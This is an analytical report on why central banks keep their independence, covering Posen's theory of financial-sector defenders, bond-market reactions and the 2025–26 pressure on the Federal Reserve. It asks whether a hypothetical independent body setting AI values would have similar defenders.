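# Who defends an independent body: central banks and a possible AI value authority

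## Central bank independence and the idea of an AI value authority

A central bank is a public institution that issues a country's currency, sets the interest rate that influences what commercial banks charge borrowers, and lends to banks when a panic cuts off their other funding. The Federal Reserve does this for the United States, and the European Central Bank (ECB) for the countries that use the euro. When a central bank raises its rate, loans become more expensive, households and firms spend less, prices rise more slowly, and some people lose their jobs. Voters hold presidents and prime ministers responsible for those job losses at the next election, so these leaders often want a lower rate than the bank does.

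Central bank independence means that law and practice protect the bank's decisions, staff and budget from elected politicians. Many countries strengthened this protection in the 1990s, and many banks still have it, although the politicians who resent it can often get the votes to change the law. One explanation is that bond investors, financial elites and international bodies react in ways that hurt any politician who attacks the bank. The attacks on the Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026 tested that explanation.

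The explanation is also relevant to AI. Somebody chooses the values that AI systems act on, and that choice could conceivably be given to a body insulated from political pressure in the way a central bank is. Nobody appears to have built such a body. It would make enemies, as central banks do, but it is much less clear that it would have defenders.

### What protects a central bank

*What is Central Bank Independence?*, from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank, divides independence into goal, instrument, financial and personnel independence. Personnel independence concerns who appoints the governor and the board, for how long, and who can dismiss them. Many laws add removal protection, which lets the government dismiss an official only for a stated cause, such as misconduct, and not over a disagreement about interest rates. Financial independence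 is partly about the bank's own budget, since ministers could easily put pressure on a bank that had to ask them for its salaries every year.

The bank also has to be free to refuse the government a loan. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), the economists Debelle and Fischer described what happens when it cannot. The finance ministry sets its deficit, the bank prints whatever money is needed to cover it, and the ministry in effect sets the inflation rate too.

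A central bank's legal independence can differ greatly from its independence in practice. Debelle and Fischer reported that average inflation in industrialised countries was lower where the law gave the central bank more independence. The link disappeared once the sample included developing countries. There, the turnover of governors was a better guide, with more frequent changes going with higher inflation. If a president replaces a governor before the end of a long legal term, the governor will still look independent to anyone who reads only the statute.

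### The temptation to inflate

The standard case for independence rests on time inconsistency, a government's temptation to later break a promise it made sincerely. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in 1977 and later won the economics prize for it. As the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) explains, a government may announce low inflation and mean it. Workers believe the announcement and accept small pay rises. The government can then cut unemployment for a while by letting prices rise faster than expected, because this makes the wages already agreed cheaper for employers.

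Some invented figures show where this leads. Suppose unemployment settles at 5 percent when inflation matches what people expected, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point for a year. The government wants 2 percent inflation. It scores each outcome by adding 12 for every percentage point of unemployment to the square of the gap between inflation and 2 percent, and a lower score is better.

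| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government delivers | Unemployment | Unhappiness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 60 |
| 2% | 5% | 3.5% | 51 |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 69 |
| 5% | 2% | 6.5% | 78 |

The government promises 2 percent inflation, and people believe it. Keeping the promise scores 60. Breaking it with 5 percent inflation scores 51, the best available, since lower is better (4 percent and 6 percent both score 52). But unions and employers can do the same calculation, so next time they expect 5 percent and write it into wages. The government can then deliver 5 percent, which scores 69, or 2 percent, which puts people out of work and scores 78. It delivers 5 percent. Although nobody lied, unemployment is back where it began and inflation is three points higher.

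One solution is to give control of the interest rate to someone who cares more about inflation than the government does. A banker who considered only inflation would always deliver 2 percent, people would learn to expect it, and the country would get its 60. The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed a milder version in 1985, but he also showed that such a banker does too little in a recession. Later theorists therefore suggested a banker who shares society's priorities but is penalized for inflation. In the example, a penalty of 6 for each point of inflation exactly cancels the temptation. New Zealand partly adopted this idea by putting its central bank governor under a contract with the government.

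None of this proves that a country needs an independent bank. Debelle and Fischer point out that economists first used time inconsistency to argue for a fixed rule on money, which a technical office could apply. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that both remedies need a reason for officials to stick to the rule or the mandate. In a 2020 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he answers that officials keep to a mandate when they care more about the esteem of the public and their professional peers than about popularity or their next job. That requires an audience able to give and withdraw esteem, so even in theory central banking depends a good deal on people outside the bank.

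Tucker's own argument for independence is constitutional. He argues that a government that controlled the printing press could spend without asking the legislature for taxes, so the elected executive is the last body that should hold it. Money and Banking's *A Primer on Central Bank Independence* (2015) adds the need to stop financial panics, which was the original reason for creating the Federal Reserve. In *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, a 2017 speech, Debelle, then deputy governor of Australia's central bank, credited independence with part of the low inflation of the 1990s and 2000s. But he conceded that, for rich countries, this judgement rested mostly on assertion, because nobody can observe the same decades without independence.

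### Choosing the aim and choosing the means

Debelle and Fischer's most useful contribution was to distinguish goal independence from instrument independence. A central bank has goal independence when it may choose its own aim, for instance by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence when it may choose only how to reach an aim that others have set. Their example of instrument independence alone was New Zealand's central bank, where the government negotiated an inflation target with the governor, who then set the interest rate. The Federal Reserve had more freedom to choose its aims because its mandate was vague.

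They firmly favoured instrument independence alone. In their comparison of 17 industrialised countries, low inflation was most closely associated with a legal duty to pursue stable money and with the bank's freedom to set its interest rate and refuse to finance the government. Rules about appointments showed no significant link. The finding is suggestive at best, because the sample was small and a national dislike of inflation could explain both the laws and the low inflation. Still, Tucker reaches a similar conclusion from legal principle. He wants the legislature to set an objective that outsiders can monitor, because an official with a vague objective has not committed to anything.

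Economists most confidently defend a body's independence to decide how to pursue aims that others have set. This kind of independence would be of least use to a body that chose values, because choosing values is choosing aims. The exception would be if a legislature first wrote down the values and left the body only to work out how AI systems should apply them.

### Consent and results

Unelected officials need a reason why anyone should obey them. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) gives two, borrowing Abraham Lincoln's phrases. Government by the people has input legitimacy, meaning that its decisions bind because the governed took part in them or consented to them. Government for the people has output legitimacy, meaning that its decisions bind because they solve problems that people share and could not solve alone. Scharpf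 treats both as parts of democracy, and most governments rely on a mixture.

The ECB relies on output legitimacy, whereas a tax passed by an elected parliament relies on input legitimacy. In July 2012, when investors feared that the euro would break up, ECB president Mario Draghi promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the currency. No electorate had voted on the promise, but Bovens and Schillemans (2020), in *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation*, credit it with calming the markets at once. That success is most of the justification such a body can offer. They also explain that politicians create these bodies for their expertise and to make promises that investors will believe. Politicians may also want to bind the next government, or to have somebody else to blame when interest rates go up.

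How much justification a decision needs depends on what it touches. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, argues that policies which violate people's deeply held convictions need stronger arguments than policies which make most people better off and offend few. He adds that an ordinary law can usually end an agency's independence if the agency stays at odds with what a majority cares about. (The ECB is an exception, since its independence sits in a treaty that every member state would have to amend.)

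Good results might still win an independent body much of the support it needs. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money, paid 30 percent of it in tax, and could pay extra for a say in which charity received the tax. They paid more when their say was larger. Yet most of them believed, correctly, that other participants would pick charities they liked too, and Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly to get the outcome they preferred. If that holds outside the laboratory, people will accept unelected officials whose decisions they expect to like. That may be enough for setting interest rates, but it is riskier to rely on where people disagree about right and wrong.

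### What an AI value authority would be

In this report, an AI value authority is a hypothetical body, insulated from elected politicians and AI companies, that decides what values AI systems should act on. Its members would settle questions such as when a model should refuse a request or how it should treat a contested moral issue.

AI developers already settle these questions. Engel also reports a test of four leading language models on three versions of the trolley problem, in which one person must die to save several. In two of the versions, Anthropic's model Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice the one person, while the other three models did so readily. Engel traces such differences to training choices that developers mostly do not disclose.

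Anthropic publishes a long document on what Claude should value, often called its constitution. The company writes these rules for its own product and can change them when it likes. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes a more open attempt in 2023, when the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about a thousand Americans, chosen to be representative, to contribute principles for a model. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility than the company's own, and the researchers trained a model on it. The experiment showed that the public can help write such a text, but it created no institution with the right to make the company follow it.

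A safety regulator also has a different job. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can do dangerous things, such as carrying out expert-level cyberattacks, and according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), its remit excludes bias, discrimination and wider social harm. Proposals for an American testing body, such as the industry-funded one Claims Journal (2026) describes, also concern dangers like biological threats. A tester can find a model safe without assessing whether its moral judgements are good.

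A government that tells companies what their models must say would be choosing values without any insulation from politics, and a new government could reverse every choice. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a middle way in which citizens would draft and revise the constitution of a state-funded model. In its tests, the text stayed stable even when half of the citizens were assumed to be malicious, as long as well-intentioned people held three quarters of the seats on the deliberating committee. The result therefore depends on who appoints the committee, which is also an old question in central banking.

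No AI value authority appears to exist as of late 2026, and no formal proposal for one is widely known, though a draft could easily have gone unnoticed. The nearest idea is probably public constitutional AI, which *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes from the legal scholar Gilad Abiri. Under it, a political community rather than the company would adopt the rules that bind a model, publish its reasons and amend the rules in public. The rules would therefore rest on public consent, whereas a central bank relies on insulation from politics. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) sketches an independent body that comes closer in form. It tests independence by who can remove a member and who pays them, a test familiar from central banking. But the body would judge only whether companies had given proper answers about who can stop their work, and would have no say over values.

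Comparisons between AI governance and central banking go back at least to 2023, when Marketplace's radio piece *What if we had something like the Federal Reserve for AI?* (2023) raised the idea. It focused on central bankers' shared expertise, which lets them see a crisis in similar ways and act alike across borders. Lumiere (2026), in *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, a private author's draft, proposes a body to certify AI models. Its structure is borrowed from the Federal Reserve, with seven commissioners serving fourteen-year terms and its own funding. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, develops the theory furthest, but the authority he compares with central banks is itself a superintelligent AI. He argues that delegation works because those who delegate can monitor the body, judge its record and take the power back, which also applies to a body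 run by human officials. None of these works discusses who would defend the body.

### The argument in five steps

The argument for expecting an AI value authority to be vulnerable has four premises and a conclusion. Any of them could be wrong, and we can say in advance what would count against each.

1. Law alone does not keep a body independent. Legislatures can repeal statutes, and governments can get round them. Cases in which politicians wanted control of a body, had the votes to take it, and were stopped by a statute and the courts with no organised group behind them would count against this.

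2. Central banks last partly because strong groups punish attacks on them. Such a group is a defender: an organised group that loses if a body's independence goes and can make whoever attacks it pay. The premise would be in trouble if investors mostly shrugged at attacks, or if politicians held back for reasons of their own, such as keeping someone to blame for high interest rates.

3. Those groups act because of particular features of monetary policy. Inflation eats into what lenders are owed, the target is often a single published number, and markets can put a price on an attack within hours. If the same groups fought equally hard for bodies with none of these features, they would seem to be defending independence in general, and the premise would fail.

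4. Setting AI values lacks those features. There is no agreed number to miss, and the harm from a bad choice may be spread thinly over millions of users. Evidence against this would be a workable public measure of the values a model acts on, or an organised group with a great deal of money riding on their staying put.

5. So an AI value authority would be more exposed than a central bank. This does not follow from the four premises alone. They show at most that the authority would lack the central banks' particular defenders, and it might find others. Courts, professional associations or a loyal public could in principle do the work that bond investors do. The conclusion would look much weaker if other independent bodies, with no investors to speak for them, had regularly survived determined attacks with that kind of help.

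## Why the financial sector defends central banks

A bank or insurer can benefit from an independent central bank for decades without doing anything to protect it, so benefiting alone does not count as defending it.

### What counts as a defender

To defend an independent body, a group must stand to lose if that independence ends, be organised, and be able to harm an attacker. The harm has to come quickly and visibly, because a president who would suffer only years later, or who could blame the damage on something else, has little reason to hold back. The group must also want the independence itself, not only the body's current decisions.

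Many supporters of an independent central bank do little to defend it. A retired teacher on a fixed pension gains a great deal from low inflation, but she has no lobby and probably does not follow appointments to the central bank's board. Public approval helps more, but answering a pollster takes little effort, and voters choose a government on many issues at once. A president can therefore attack a popular central bank and still win the next election.

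A group that has captured an independent body is hard to tell from one that defends it, because both praise the body in quiet years. They behave differently once the body does something that hurts them. Suppose the central bank raises its rate, bank profits fall, and the president offers to force the rate back down. Banks that defend the central bank's independence would tell the president to leave it alone, while banks that have captured it would accept the offer.

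Some critics would count the financial sector among the groups that have captured central banks. Palley (2019), in *Central Bank Independence*, argues that independence serves to entrench the interests behind neoliberal economics. According to *On the Impossibility of Central Bank Independence*, central banks have in effect struck a bargain that keeps ordinary savers content with steady consumer prices and financiers content with cheap credit, which pushes up the prices of shares and other assets. Even if the critics are right about who profits, financiers might still defend the central bank in a year when it cost them money, depending on why they want it to be independent.

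### Why independence needs supporters

The economist Adam Posen, who later sat on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, made the best-known argument that the financial sector protects central banks. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, first argues that low inflation does not benefit everyone. Studies he cited found that reducing inflation led to, if anything, greater job losses where the central bank was more independent. Inflation also moves wealth from lenders to borrowers. If someone owes 100,000 at a fixed rate and prices double, the debt is worth half as much in real terms, and the lender bears the loss. Some people would therefore be better off if politicians took over the central bank.

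People who oppose a central bank's decisions will press the government to overrule it. Posen took up an objection that the economist Bennett McCallum had raised against the time-inconsistency case for independence. If a government cannot bind itself to low inflation, handing the job to a central bank does not solve the problem, because the government can still be tempted to break its promise to leave the bank alone.

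Posen argued that because central bankers know politicians can curtail their independence, they will fight inflation consistently only if some group can protect them from the political consequences. He noted that even the US Supreme Court has at times softened its rulings to protect itself.

Small savers, pensioners and importers also dislike inflation, but Posen focused on the financial sector because policymakers already listen to it. Financial firms are the main outside source of information and advice on monetary policy. They hire former central bankers and supply some of the candidates for governor. In the United States, commercial banks own shares in the regional Reserve Banks and nominate some of the directors.

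Financial firms also have a reason to dislike inflation, since banks are net lenders. Posen cited a study of American banks between 1962 and 1985 in which unexpected inflation lowered bank share prices more than most others. Later research is mixed. Wilson and Heckelman (2021), in *Targeting Inflation Targeting*, list one study in which bank profits rose slightly with inflation, three that found no relation and one in which profits fell. They still expect banks to prefer low inflation, since high inflation tends to be unpredictable, which makes returns volatile and drives households out of deposits and into property. Inflation therefore plausibly hurts banks, but perhaps not by much.

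Banks can also lose when a central bank fights inflation. Posen pointed to the trouble American financial firms had after the Federal Reserve began raising rates in February 1994. On his account, they accept this because they have no other way to get low inflation. A bank can win a tax break by lobbying, but it cannot strike a deal with the government over next year's price level. Only a central bank has the expertise and standing to deliver low inflation, and it can do so only if politicians leave it alone. This is the best reason to think that financiers want the independence itself. But they want it as a means to low inflation, and their support could fade if they stopped wanting that.

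### Why bankers organise and savers do not

Posen took his account of lobbying from the economist Mancur Olson, whose *The Logic of Collective Action* appeared in 1965. Olson argued that people are more likely to join a common effort when each member gains more than they put in and members can see who is not contributing. Small groups with large stakes meet both conditions more easily than large groups with small stakes.

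Suppose that political control of the central bank would cost each of a country's ten biggest banks 50 million, and each of its 50 million savers 100. The savers would lose 5 billion in total, ten times as much as the banks. If a lobbying campaign costing 5 million would save the central bank's independence, any one of the ten banks could pay for all of it and still be 45 million better off. A saver who gave 100, all she stood to lose, would cover only a fifty-thousandth of the cost. The banks would also notice at once if one of them failed to pay its share, while nobody could keep track of the savers. So if the campaign happens, the banks will probably be the ones who run it.

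Posen reasoned that a financial sector split into rival camps would lobby less effectively than a united one. He expected central banks to be more independent where financial firms shared an outlook and where the political system gave a national lobby good access.

### Posen's test

To check this he needed a number for how effectively each country's financial sector could oppose inflation. He built one from four features.

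| Feature | Score | Why it should matter |
|---|---|---|
| Universal banking: banks may deal in at least two of lending, securities and insurance | 1 if yes, 0 if no | When inflation moves customers from loans to shares, the business stays within the same firms, so they have less to quarrel over |
| Supervision of banks outside the central bank | 1 if outside, 0.5 if shared, 0 if the central bank does it alone | Banks have no disputes over regulation to distract them from supporting the central bank |
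| Federal system of government | 1 if yes, 0 if no | Lobbies that can present a united front across regions gain influence over national issues |
| Party fragmentation: the chance that two legislators picked at random belong to different parties | 0 to 1, subtracted from the total | With fewer parties, national leaders decide more, and national lobbies can reach them |

The index adds the scores for universal banking, outside supervision and federalism and subtracts the score for fragmentation, so it can range from −1 to 3. A federal country with universal banking, a separate banking supervisor and two parties of equal size would score about 2.5.

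Posen calculated the index for 17 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in each decade from the 1950s to the 1980s, giving 68 country-decades. To measure independence, he used the economist Alex Cukierman's index, which scores central bank laws from 0 to 1. The average country scored 0.39.

Central banks were more independent where the financial sector was better placed to oppose inflation. An increase of one standard deviation (0.86) in Posen's index was associated with an increase of 0.10 in the independence score, nearly two-thirds of that score's standard deviation. It was also associated with annual inflation that was 1.3 percentage points lower, in a sample where inflation averaged 5.3 percent.

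Posen then put his index and legal independence into the same equations to see which predicted inflation. His index still did, but legal independence did not, and in three of the four equations its estimated effect on inflation was slightly positive. He concluded that the low inflation economists had credited to independent central banks was due to the political support behind those banks.

This result does not fit Posen's theory well. If financiers lower inflation by protecting the central bank's independence, then independence should still predict inflation after we account for the financiers. One possible explanation is that Cukierman's scores record only statutes, and a strong financial sector better indicates how independent a central bank is in practice. Another is that financiers persuade governments directly, and an independent central bank is only one more sign of their influence.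 Posen's data cannot show which explanation is right. However, *The politics of central bank independence* (de Haan and Eijffinger, 2016) reports a pooled analysis of earlier studies in which independence was associated with lower inflation, even after correcting for journals' preference for positive results.

The links weakened when Posen added fifteen Asian and Latin American countries and looked at 1960 to 1989. A rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a rise of only 0.07 in independence. The index was a statistically significant predictor of lower inflation in two of three equations and just missed significance in the third. Party fragmentation was no longer related to independence. Posen suggested this might be because the larger sample included countries that were not democracies.

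Posen's highest score, 2.81 for Belgium in the 1980s, appears to be a mistake. It is possible only if Belgium's party fragmentation was 0.19, which on his definition means that two legislators picked at random would come from the same party about four times in five. But the Belgian parliament of the 1980s had around a dozen parties, none with as much as a quarter of the seats, so the true figure must have been above 0.8. This may be a single slip, but if the fragmentation figures for the rich countries were entered the wrong way round, the result for fragmentation would reverse, and central banks would be more independent where parliaments were more divided. Readers cannot check this from the article because Posen did not print the scores country by country.

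The bigger weakness is that the index measures only whether bankers could organise and would find politicians receptive to their lobbying. It gives no evidence that bankers in any of the 17 countries spoke up for a central bank under attack, or that a politician backed down because they did.

### Allies that the central bank does not supervise

Posen expected commercial banks to be less loyal to a central bank that also supervises them, even though supervision gives it power over them. A supervised bank has disputes with the central bank over how much it may lend or how inspectors treat it. It may spend its lobbying budget on reducing the central bank's powers, or ask for lower interest rates to make the rules easier to live with. If another agency supervises the banks, they have only monetary policy to discuss with the central bank, and they mostly agree with it on that.

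The evidence for this is mixed. Among the 17 rich countries, inflation was 2 to 2.5 percentage points lower where the central bank had no part in supervision, after controlling for the other features. But the link between supervision and the central bank's legal independence was too weak to distinguish from chance. In the larger sample, both links were negligible once Posen controlled for differences between regions.

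Posen also reported a strong link with a different measure of independence, an average of two older indices. One of those indices deducts points from a central bank that supervises banks, so part of the link is built into the measure. De Haan and Eijffinger note that economists have severely criticised this deduction, because it is not obvious that supervising banks makes a central bank less independent of politicians.

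Posen predicted that the planned European Central Bank would hold inflation down well, partly because it would not supervise banks and so would rarely clash with them. Since November 2014, however, the ECB has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area. If Posen was right, this has made it harder for the ECB to keep the banks' support. The Federal Reserve also supervises banks, alongside other agencies, so American banks have always had grievances against it as well as reasons to protect it.

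### When banks profit from inflation

Brazil shows how far banks' support for a central bank depends on how they make their money. Inflation there was very high for much of the post-war period, and banks invested heavily in automation and branches to keep up with prices. They earned large profits by lending to the government and by investing customers' money in the short time before it had to be paid out. Bank profits fell along with inflation after Brazil introduced a new currency, the real, in 1994.

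Brazil would have scored almost one standard deviation above the average on Posen's index, because it was federal and had universal banking in the 1970s and 1980s. Its banks were well placed to lobby but had no reason to lobby against inflation. Posen thought it perhaps no coincidence that Brazil had more trouble ending hyperinflation than its neighbours.

Posen left Brazil and Argentina out of his statistics because he argued that banks in such countries adapt to inflation instead of opposing it. He also left out any decade in which a country's inflation averaged more than 30 percent a year. These exclusions follow from his theory, but they also removed a hard test of it. If strong financial sectors support inflation once they have learned to profit from it, then among high-inflation countries a higher score should go with *more* inflation, which Posen could have checked but did not.

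Posen (2010) discussed Brazil again in a speech, *When Central Banks Buy Bonds*. He said that the country's central bank had at first used its independence to accommodate high inflation, and began to fight inflation only after Brazil's politics and social conditions had changed. So financiers only loosely meet the condition of wanting independence for its own sake, because they want it only as long as their business depends on stable prices.

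### Other explanations and later evidence

Posen's results could appear even if bankers did nothing. His theory predicts independent central banks in federal countries, but so do two other explanations. De Haan and Eijffinger's survey includes research suggesting that state governments like an independent central bank because it keeps monetary policy out of the national government's hands. Other researchers point out that a government finds it harder to overturn a central bank's independence when many people have to agree to the change.

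Bernhard's *A Political Explanation of Variations in Central Bank Independence* (1998) offers another rival explanation, based on coalition politics. It argues that ministers know more about monetary policy than their backbenchers and coalition partners do, which causes conflict. An independent central bank eases the conflict by taking the decisions out of ministers' hands. The theory therefore predicts that politicians will choose one where backbenchers or coalition partners can credibly threaten to abandon the government. Coalitions are more common where there are many parties, so Bernhard's theory and Posen's make opposite predictions about the effect of party fragmentation, the measure on which Posen's figure for Belgium looks wrong.

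*Variation in Central Bank Independence across Countries* (de Haan and van 't Hag, 1995), an early independent test of Posen's theory, examined seven explanations for why some central banks are more independent than others. It found only limited support for his predictions that central banks are more independent in countries with universal banking or outside supervision of banks. Countries with a worse history of inflation did have more independent central banks, which suggests that the public's memory of inflation can matter as well as a banking lobby.

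King (2001), in *Distributional Politics and Central Bank Independence*, followed the debates over reform in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the 1980s and 1990s. He considered lobbying by groups opposed to inflation as one of four explanations, but found instead that politicians gave the central bank independence when monetary experts agreed on it and a leading politician was willing to push the law through parliament. This counts strongly against the view that bankers create independent central banks. It counts less against the claim that bankers protect them, since a group may do nothing to create a body and still fight to keep it. King's cases cover only the moment of reform, so we cannot tell from them what would have happened if a later government had tried to undo it.

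Wilson and Heckelman came closer to observing lobbies directly. They used a published directory of trade associations to count bank and labour associations in 154 countries between 1985 and 2008, and adjusted the counts for each country's income. Countries with more bank associations were more likely to have adopted an inflation target, and those with more labour associations were less likely.

The pattern came mainly from countries with weaker democracies. In the strongest democracies, neither kind of association made a detectable difference, and the average effect of both disappeared when Wilson and Heckelman left out countries that joined the euro. Their study is also about inflation targets, not protection from politicians. Still, the study gives little reason to expect that bank lobbies decide the matter in a country like the United States, even though it had more bank associations than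 any other country in the sample.

By 2010 Posen had loosened his theory. He still held that support in society, not statutes, protects a central bank. He said later studies had confirmed this, though not necessarily with the sources of support he had first proposed. But he now put more weight on a central bank's results. In unfinished work with Kenneth Kuttner, he found that more than 70 percent of the central banks in a small sample had already brought inflation down considerably before they became independent. The Bank of England had run a successful inflation target for nearly five years before the government gave it control of interest rates in 1997. Posen also attributed the Federal Reserve's loss of independence in the 1940s, which lasted until 1951, to its failures in the Great Depression. On this view, a central bank that does its job badly will have few defenders, whatever bankers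 think of it.

### From bankers to lenders

Much of this research examines why some central banks are more independent than others. Kern and Seddon (2020), in *The Politics of Reversing Central Bank Independence*, ask when governments take independence away, which is a more useful question. They build on Posen but shift the emphasis from banks in general to those who lend to governments.

Lenders worry that a government that controls the money supply will create money to repay its debts, leaving them with currency that buys much less than the money they lent did. An independent central bank takes that control away from the government. It can also monitor the public finances, which saves lenders some of that work. Kern and Seddon therefore expect independence to last while lenders can put joint pressure on governments, and to fail when lenders lose that power just as a government badly wants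 control of money.

The main evidence for this argument is the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank before 1945, which the Nazi government took control of in the 1930s. One case cannot prove much, and the Nazis also destroyed the independence of almost every other German institution, including many in which foreign lenders had no interest. The Reichsbank might therefore have lost its independence even if its creditors had been strong.

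Lenders, however, can put quick and visible pressure on a president, which bank lobbyists cannot easily do because lobbying is slow and mostly private. If lenders demand higher interest rates, the borrowing costs of a government that has to borrow every month can rise the same day.

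## How bond markets raise the cost of an attack

Bond investors can put pressure on a president without a lobby. An investor who thinks the president is about to take control of interest rates can sell her bonds that morning, which protects her money whether or not anybody else sells. When thousands of investors sell at once, the government has to pay more to borrow, even if none of them thought about the central bank's independence.

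Bond investors are therefore unusual defenders of a central bank. They have no organisation that could warn a president in advance or offer him a deal afterwards, and no lasting stake in who sets interest rates. Investors who already hold long bonds lose when politicians take over the central bank, but later buyers can ask for a yield that compensates for the extra inflation, and then have little reason to want the old arrangement back.

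### From an attack to a higher yield

The yield on a bond is the yearly return a buyer gets at the current price. A bond that pays $40 a year forever yields 4 percent if it costs $1,000. If worried holders sell and the price drops to $800, the bond yields 5 percent. The government pays no more on bonds it has already sold, but it has to match the new yield when it sells more.

An attack on the central bank can raise both parts of the yield on a ten-year bond. The first part is the average short-term interest rate that investors expect over the ten years. The second is the term premium, the extra yield they ask for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones, largely because inflation could turn out worse than they expect.

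Suppose the short-term rate is 3.5 percent, investors expect it to stay there, and they ask for a term premium of 0.7 points. The ten-year yield is then 4.2 percent. The president then takes control of the central bank. Investors expect him to hold the short rate at 2.5 percent for two years, and they expect his successors to need 4.25 percent for the other eight to bring inflation back down, which averages 3.9 percent over the ten years. Investors are also less sure about inflation, so they ask for a premium of 1 point. The ten-year yield rises by 0.7 points to 4.9 percent, even though the president has cut the short rate by a point.

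KfW (2025), Germany's state development bank, warned in September 2025 that if politicians forced the Federal Reserve to keep its rate low while inflation was high and the economy stagnant, financing costs could rise despite the low rate.

Investors have some reason to expect inflation when the Federal Reserve gives in to a president. In a column for professional investors, Verdickt reports research in which presidential pressure on the Fed raised the price level sharply and persistently but hardly affected the real economy. In the classic case, Richard Nixon pushed the Fed chairman, Arthur Burns, in 1971 to cut interest rates before the 1972 election.

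The dollar falls too, because lower short-term interest rates reduce the return on dollar deposits and investors who fear inflation want fewer dollars. Imports then cost more, which adds to inflation. In most scares, investors buy dollars and Treasury securities (the US government's debt) for safety, so both gain value. When both fall on the same day, investors are probably worried about the United States itself. GAO, Congress's audit office, lists a smaller international role for the dollar as a risk to foreign demand for Treasuries.

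Households feel a rise in bond yields mainly through mortgages, because American mortgage rates follow the ten-year yield more closely than they follow the Federal Reserve's own rate. On a 30-year loan of $400,000, a rise from 6.5 to 7 percent adds about $133 to the monthly payment. People who already have a fixed-rate mortgage pay nothing extra, and home buyers may not connect their higher payments with a dispute about the central bank.

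### What a higher yield costs the government

When yields rise, the government's extra interest each year equals the rise multiplied by the debt it refinances or newly issues. The US Treasury's *Treasury Presentation to TBAC* (2026), prepared for a committee of investors that advises it on borrowing, gives the amounts. At the end of July 2026, the government had $31.4 trillion of debt in the market, including about $7.0 trillion in bills, which fall due within a year. The Treasury was also on course to sell private investors $4.4 trillion of longer notes and bonds in the fiscal year ending in September. So about $11.4 trillion takes on a new interest rate in a year.

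If every rate rose by 0.1 percentage points, yearly interest would go up by $11.4 billion at first. That is about 1 percent of this year's interest costs, which will exceed $1 trillion according to *1% Higher Interest Rates Add $3.5 Trillion in Debt*, by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for lower deficits. The increase would grow as old bonds fell due and were replaced at the higher rate, reaching about $31 billion a year once the whole $31.4 trillion of debt carried that rate.

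The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, makes estimates of this kind over ten years. The 2024 edition of its *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* describes a regular scenario in which all interest rates are 0.1 points higher each year than forecast. In the latest edition (2026), four unfavourable scenarios each add between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits over 2027–2036. Using CBO's interactive tool, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget put the cost of a 0.1-point rise at $387 billion, which is under 2 percent of the $24.4 trillion in deficits that CBO already projects. A full point would add $3.5 trillion to the debt.

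These figures overstate what an attack on the Federal Reserve would cost at first, because they assume that every rate rises. A president who takes control of the central bank does so to push short rates down, and the government borrows heavily at those rates. Bill rates respond quickly to cuts: the US Treasury's *Note 12. Federal Debt and Interest Payable* (2026) shows that the average rate on bills fell from 5.2 to 4.2 percent in the year to September 2025, when the Federal Reserve was cutting rates. The average rate on notes rose from 2.7 to 3.1 percent that year, as the Treasury replaced older notes that carried lower rates.

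Suppose the president forces a quarter-point interest rate cut, and investors respond by asking for an extra half point on all debt of ten years or longer. Rates on two- to seven-year notes don't change.

| Debt that takes on a new rate within a year | Amount | Change in rate | Change in yearly interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | $7.0 trillion | −0.25 points | −$17.5 billion |
| Notes of two to seven years | $3.3 trillion | none | none |
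| Notes and bonds of ten years or longer | $1.06 trillion | +0.5 points | +$5.3 billion |

The government saves about $12 billion in the first year. Each year it sells another $1.06 trillion of long debt at the higher yield, which adds $5.3 billion to its annual interest costs. From the fourth year, the extra interest on long debt exceeds the savings on bills. The government's total extra interest exceeds its total savings only in the sixth year, which is beyond a president's four-year term.

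The example is crude. Investors might demand much more than half a point, and if inflation rose sharply, a later government would have to raise short rates, which would increase the interest cost on all $7 trillion of bills within months. But the Treasury could delay the cost by selling fewer long bonds and more bills. The budget by itself therefore gives a president focused on the short term little reason to leave the central bank alone. Trump has argued for lower rates on the ground that they would reduce the government's interest payments.

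The cost of an attack would show up sooner in forecasts than in interest payments. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported in February that CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, had said that the agency's projections assume an independent Federal Reserve and that interest rates could be higher without one.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Soon after returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump began pressing the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. The first large market reaction came on 21 April, when he called its chair, Jerome Powell, a "major loser" after several days of talk about dismissing him. Shares fell by more than 2 percent, the dollar fell to its lowest level in about three years, and the ten-year Treasury yield rose by just under 0.1 percentage points. Hansen (2025), in *Why the US Fed's Independence Matters to Markets and the Economy*, told investors that a politicised central bank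 could bring higher inflation and interest rates. On 22 April Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell, and shares recovered.

This looks like deterrence, but Trump had also announced very large tariffs at the start of that month. Investors were already selling American assets, so nobody can say how much of the fall on 21 April was about Powell.

A clearer example came on 16 July 2025, when several news organisations reported that Trump was likely to fire Powell soon. The 30-year yield rose by as much as about a tenth of a percentage point, to above 5 percent, and the dollar lost around 1 percent. Trump denied the reports within about an hour, and most of the moves had reversed by the end of the day. Little else changed in that hour, so investors were almost certainly reacting to the prospect of a dismissal. But a brief rise in yields costs the government nothing unless it is selling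 bonds at the time.

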